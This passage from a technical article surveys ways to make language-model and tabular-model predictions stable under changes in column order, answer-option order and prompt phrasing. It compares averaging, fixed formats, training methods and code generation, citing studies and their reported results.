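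When the output is a class, a majority vote usually replaces the average, and the guarantee no longer holds because accuracy is not convex. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly under 40% of the orders, a vote over all the orders is always wrong, while a single random order is right 40% of the time. If the model is correct under 60% of the orders, the vote is always right. Voting therefore helps only if, on most of the questions where order matters, the model is right under more than half of the orders. In the multiple-choice tests of Egressy and Stühmer, voting over every order of the options removed the sensitivity and gave the ordinary models their best accuracy on random orders, but it took 24 runs per question with four options.

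### Sampling the orders

Ten columns can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. At one second per reply, averaging over all of them for a single house would take six weeks, so in practice we have to average over a sample of orders.

If the predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across all orders, the average over $k$ random orders has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ around the average over all orders. Suppose the predicted price of a house has a standard deviation of 10,000 euros across orders. Averaging over 25 random orders reduces this to about 2,000 euros. If two employees each draw their own 25 orders, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 2,800 euros. Reducing the standard deviation of a single average to 100 euros would take about 10,000 runs per house.

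Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove that exact invariance by averaging generally takes a number of runs proportional to the number of possible changes. For approximate invariance, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes, which is about 15 for the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten items. It also depends on how close the approximation has to be. Their result is for one fixed list of changes that works for every function in a class. A user with one model doesn't need such a list, because averaging the model's predictions over $k$ random orders leaves, on average, $1/k$ of the squared variation due to order, however many orders exist.

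The employees could also agree on a list of 25 column orders, specified by column name instead of by position in the file. Both would then send the model the same 25 texts, and their results would differ only by the noise floor.

Some outputs, such as rankings, have no obvious average. *Found in the Middle* (2023) shuffles the list several times, asks the model for a ranking each time, and picks the ranking that is closest overall to the answers. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite order.

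Reported gains in accuracy are modest. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), a tabular foundation model, averages predictions over up to 32 versions of each table with shifted columns, shifted class numbers and rescaled values, for an improvement described as "marginal but consistent". *RE-PRESENT* (2026) gives selected multiple-choice questions to a group of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a second time, with the options reordered. This raised accuracy by 0.40 to 1.05 percentage points, depending on the random order. A second order can help because the errors under the two orders overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.34.

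For multiple-choice questions, *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) describes a correction that needs far fewer runs. It weights each answer letter so that the model uses all the letters equally often over many questions. This removes a general preference for "A", but an individual answer can still change with the order of the options.

It is safer to average the outputs of a finished model than to train a model on averaged outputs. Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on their average output over a few random rotations of each picture. The averaged output improved, but the output for any single rotation got worse as training went on, so anyone using these networks would have to keep averaging over several rotations for each prediction.

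### One fixed format

Canonicalisation gives repeatable answers with less computation by rewriting every table in a standard form before the model receives it. A short program can rename the headings from an agreed list, sort the columns alphabetically and write all numbers with a decimal point. Tables that differ only in these respects then become the same text, so a single run is enough for exact invariance.

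The program has to standardise the column names before it sorts the columns, or renaming them can change their order. Alphabetical sorting leaves columns X0 to X9 as they are, but if their names are changed to words, it puts "Eighth_Variable" first and "Third_Variable" last. To standardise the names, the program needs a list that matches equivalents such as "size_sqm" and "Area (m²)", and somebody has to write that list. Sorting the rows by price would be a mistake, because the position of house 6 could then look like a clue to its price.

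Unlike averaging, a fixed format sets no limit on the error. In the row-order example, the standard order could as easily be the one with an error of 1.4803 as the one with 0.8749. Testing several formats on labelled data would help, but the chosen format may suit only one model. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) tested 100 prompt styles on questions about Wikipedia tables and found that the best table format differed between models, so users have to test their choice again when the provider replaces the model.

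A fixed format leaves the model as sensitive as before. Changes that the program does not cover, such as a reworded question, still affect the answer, and so does random variation between runs. A fixed format is still the obvious first step for the mortgage lender whose two employees got two prices from the same data. It takes almost no work, and an auditor then needs only the data, the program and the model version to know exactly what text the model received.

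### Training on varied presentations

Augmentation, the simplest way to train for invariance, shows the model each training example in several presentations with the same correct answer. Training then minimises the average loss over presentations,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(f(gx_i), y_i)\big].$$

Training on several versions of each example pulls the predictions for those versions towards the same answer, but it does not force the predictions to agree across versions of other inputs. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, and the predictions for the four orientations of new digits drew closer together. For pictures of clothes rotated in the same way, the predictions drifted further apart as training continued.

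Lyle and colleagues prove that full augmentation produces exact invariance for a linear model with a strictly convex loss. Such invariance can be harmful. If we shuffled each house's values separately and dropped the headings, the three weights would have to be equal, and an extra year of age would raise the predicted price as much as an extra square metre. A language model's prompt can avoid this problem because each heading can move with its value.

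Other methods change the loss. A consistency penalty measures how far the model's output probabilities $p$ and $q$ for two phrasings of the same question differ, and adds this to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p, q), \qquad \text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$, KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one phrasing and 60% under the other, JS is about 0.06. It is zero if the two agree, even on a wrong answer, so the usual loss has to stay in.

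Contrastive alignment works on the model's internal vectors instead. Let $s^+$ be the similarity between the vectors for two phrasings of one question, and $s^-$ the similarity to the vector for a different question. The added loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum \exp(s^-/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Training lowers it by moving the phrasings of one question together and different questions apart.

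*PEARL* (2025) trains a language model on the orders of prompt examples that it handles worst, much as group-robust training focuses on the group on which a model performs worst. A small helper network searches for these orders during training and is discarded afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning over column orders

*TabXLLM*, mentioned at the start for its sentence template, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that receive high rewards. For each row, it writes out the columns in four random orders and has the model produce five answers to each. A correct class gets a reward of 1, a wrong class in the right format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. A predicted number gets 1 if it is within 10% of the true value and 0.5 if it is within 50%.

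Training then measures how far each reward is above or below its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. The developers make this comparison once among the five answers for the same column order and once among all 20, and give the second comparison nine times the weight. Suppose the model gets all five answers right under one order and all 15 wrong under the others. Within each order the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from that comparison. Among all 20, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learns from the order it answered correctly.

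The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. On 50 classification datasets that it had trained on, its accuracy on test rows averaged 84.4%, compared with 84.1% for TabPFN v2 and 84.0% for CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. On 53 datasets it had not trained on, it reached 75.4% with 32 labelled examples in the prompt, compared with 74.0% for CatBoost fitted to the same number of examples. TabPFN was better at predicting numbers when all the training data were available. The study gives no error bars, so these small leads are uncertain.

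A better-controlled comparison gave every version of the training 20 answers per row. The full method beat training with one random column order per row by 7.8 points in classification, so comparing answers across orders as well as varying them was considerably better than only varying them.

These results measure accuracy, but they don't show how often the trained model still changes its prediction when someone reorders the columns. The accompanying theory doesn't show this either, since one of its propositions assumes that the model responds the same way to both orders and concludes from this that the expected reward is the same.

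### A comparison of training methods

The most direct comparison of these approaches is Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 language datasets. The models then answered questions from 11 other datasets, each in 5 to 15 human-written phrasings. Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, measures its overlap with the correct answer.

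Sadrieh first asked whether some phrasings are simply bad or whether different phrasings suit different questions. The thesis compares two gaps. One is the gap between the best and worst phrasing for each question, averaged over questions. The other is the gap between the phrasings' average scores. The share of the variation due to the interaction of phrasing and question is

$$1 - \frac{\text{gap between average scores}}{\text{average gap per question}}.$$

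If phrasing A works only for question 1 and phrasing B only for question 2, both phrasings average 50%, but every question has a gap of 1, and the share of sensitivity that does not show up in a comparison of average scores is 100%. Over all models and datasets, this share was 54%, so no fixed phrasing could be best for every question.

Training on several phrasings of the same questions at once can also push a weight in opposite directions. In the smaller Llama model, at least two phrasings conflicted in this way for 57% of the weights, and averaging the changes reduced their size by about a fifth. But 57% is well below the 94% expected if each of five phrasings pushed a weight in a random direction. Some cancellation is also desirable, because it removes the part of the change that fits only one wording.

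Sadrieh's remedy for these conflicts, gradient merging, first drops a fifth of the values from each phrasing, either the smallest or a random selection. For each weight, it then finds whether the positive or negative values have the larger total and averages only the values on that side. If the values for a weight are +3, +2 and −1, merging applies the mean of +3 and +2, which is 2.5, while ordinary training applies the mean of all three, 1.33.

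| Training method | Average score | Variation in each question's score across phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| All phrasings, randomly mixed | 1.4 to 4.1 points above training on one phrasing | no reliable reduction |
| Consistency penalty | best on the larger Llama, below training on one phrasing on both Qwen models | lowest on the larger Llama, highest on both Qwen models |
| Contrastive alignment | never better than the best simple mixture | never better than the best simple mixture |
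| Gradient merging | lower on the small Llama, among the best on the small Qwen | roughly halved on the two small models, no advantage on the two large ones |

Sadrieh trained all the weights of the small models but used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, on the large ones. The thesis attributes the failure of merging on the large models to LoRA, but the comparison can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size. The directions conflicted about as often in the large Llama (63%) as in the small one, so the conflicts alone do not determine whether merging helps. Mixed training took several times as many steps as training on one phrasing, which may explain part of its higher score.

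Sensitivity remained large under every method. The gap between a model's best and worst phrasings was still 34 to 57% of its average score.

### Do the gains extend to new changes?

Sadrieh also tested the models on new questions from the training datasets, with the phrasings used in training. On these questions, the consistency penalty gave the two Llama models the most similar output probabilities across phrasings. That advantage disappeared on new tasks with new phrasings. The rotated digits and clothes showed the same pattern.

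Contrastive alignment brought the vectors together at the end of the correct answer, where training applied the loss, but hardly at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models, and the vectors there separated by meaning. But the average score stayed about the same in one model and fell by 4.4 points in the other, and the answers became no steadier.

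As the number of training phrasings per dataset rose from one to about six, the models generally scored higher on new tasks and their answers varied less. Most of the benefit came from the first few phrasings.

None of this involved tables. A model trained on random column orders will probably handle other random orders, since they come from the same distribution. A new file format or naming style is a different kind of change, and I would not expect training on shuffled columns to help with it unless a test showed that it did.

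### Having the model write code

When a language model writes a program to make a prediction, the prediction has the same invariances as the method the program uses. For example, a regression that refers to columns by name is unaffected by their order, but nearest neighbours without rescaling would still be sensitive to units.

The model also has to decide which columns to include, and their names can affect this choice too. In the house table, a heading like "House" indicates that the first column is only a label. If someone renames it "X0" and the script includes it as a feature, the regression has to learn five numbers from five prices. It fits the prices perfectly, giving each step in the house number a weight of +146 and each square metre a weight of about −3.7, and predicts 779,000 euros for house 6. No one seems to have tested how often names mislead current models in this way.

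The closest evidence comes from mathematics questions. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve 1,000 pairs of grade-school problems by reasoning in words, by writing one program, or by writing code in steps and seeing each result. The second problem in each pair has the same method of solution but different names and numbers, so its answer differs. The table gives percentages of the 1,000 pairs.

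| Method | Original correct | Changed version correct | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Code in steps | 96.4 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Code did not make the answers steadier. Reasoning did slightly better on every measure, but the differences may be due to chance (p = 0.096). The sample also contains many variants of the same problems. In one problem about corn and cannoli, both code methods failed on 9 of 11 changed versions, while reasoning failed on 2. That problem could account for about half of the gap between reasoning and the single program.

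Running code is not enough, because the computer can correctly carry out a wrong plan. For example, one problem asks how long Mike spends each week writing to three pen pals. The answer is three hours, but the model working in steps answered six every time it was given the original problem, apparently because it also counted the letters Mike receives. Code helps more when the difficulty is arithmetic. In earlier work that Kutakh cites, program-writing models lost about 14% of their accuracy when the numbers were replaced with much larger ones, while models reasoning in words lost about 70%.

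The sandbox results on damaged tables were encouraging. Using code for tables also produces a script that people can inspect and keep. Once the lender has checked the script and runs it unchanged on every new file, the language model is no longer involved in the valuation, so its sensitivity can't affect the price.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in whether they guarantee anything and in who can apply them.

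| Remedy | Guarantee | Needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | exact invariance to order; error no higher than the average over orders, if the error measure is convex | repeated access to the model | one run per order: 6 for three columns, 3,628,800 for ten |
| Average over $k$ random orders | the same limit on expected error; variation shrinks with $\sqrt{k}$ | repeated access to the model | $k$ runs |
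| One fixed format | identical input text for the changes it covers; no limit on error | a short program and an agreed list of names | almost nothing per run, but new tests for each new model |
| Training on mixed presentations | none | access to training and labelled examples | longer training, no extra cost in use |
| Consistency penalty or contrastive alignment | none | the same, plus presentations that share one correct answer | extra tuning, with results that vary by model |
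| Gradient merging | none | control over each training step | memory for a separate gradient per phrasing |
| Reinforcement learning over column orders | none | rows with known answers | 20 generated answers per row in each pass through the data |
| Code | the invariances of the chosen method, if the script names its columns | a place to run code and someone to check it | checking time; a wrong plan gives a wrong answer |
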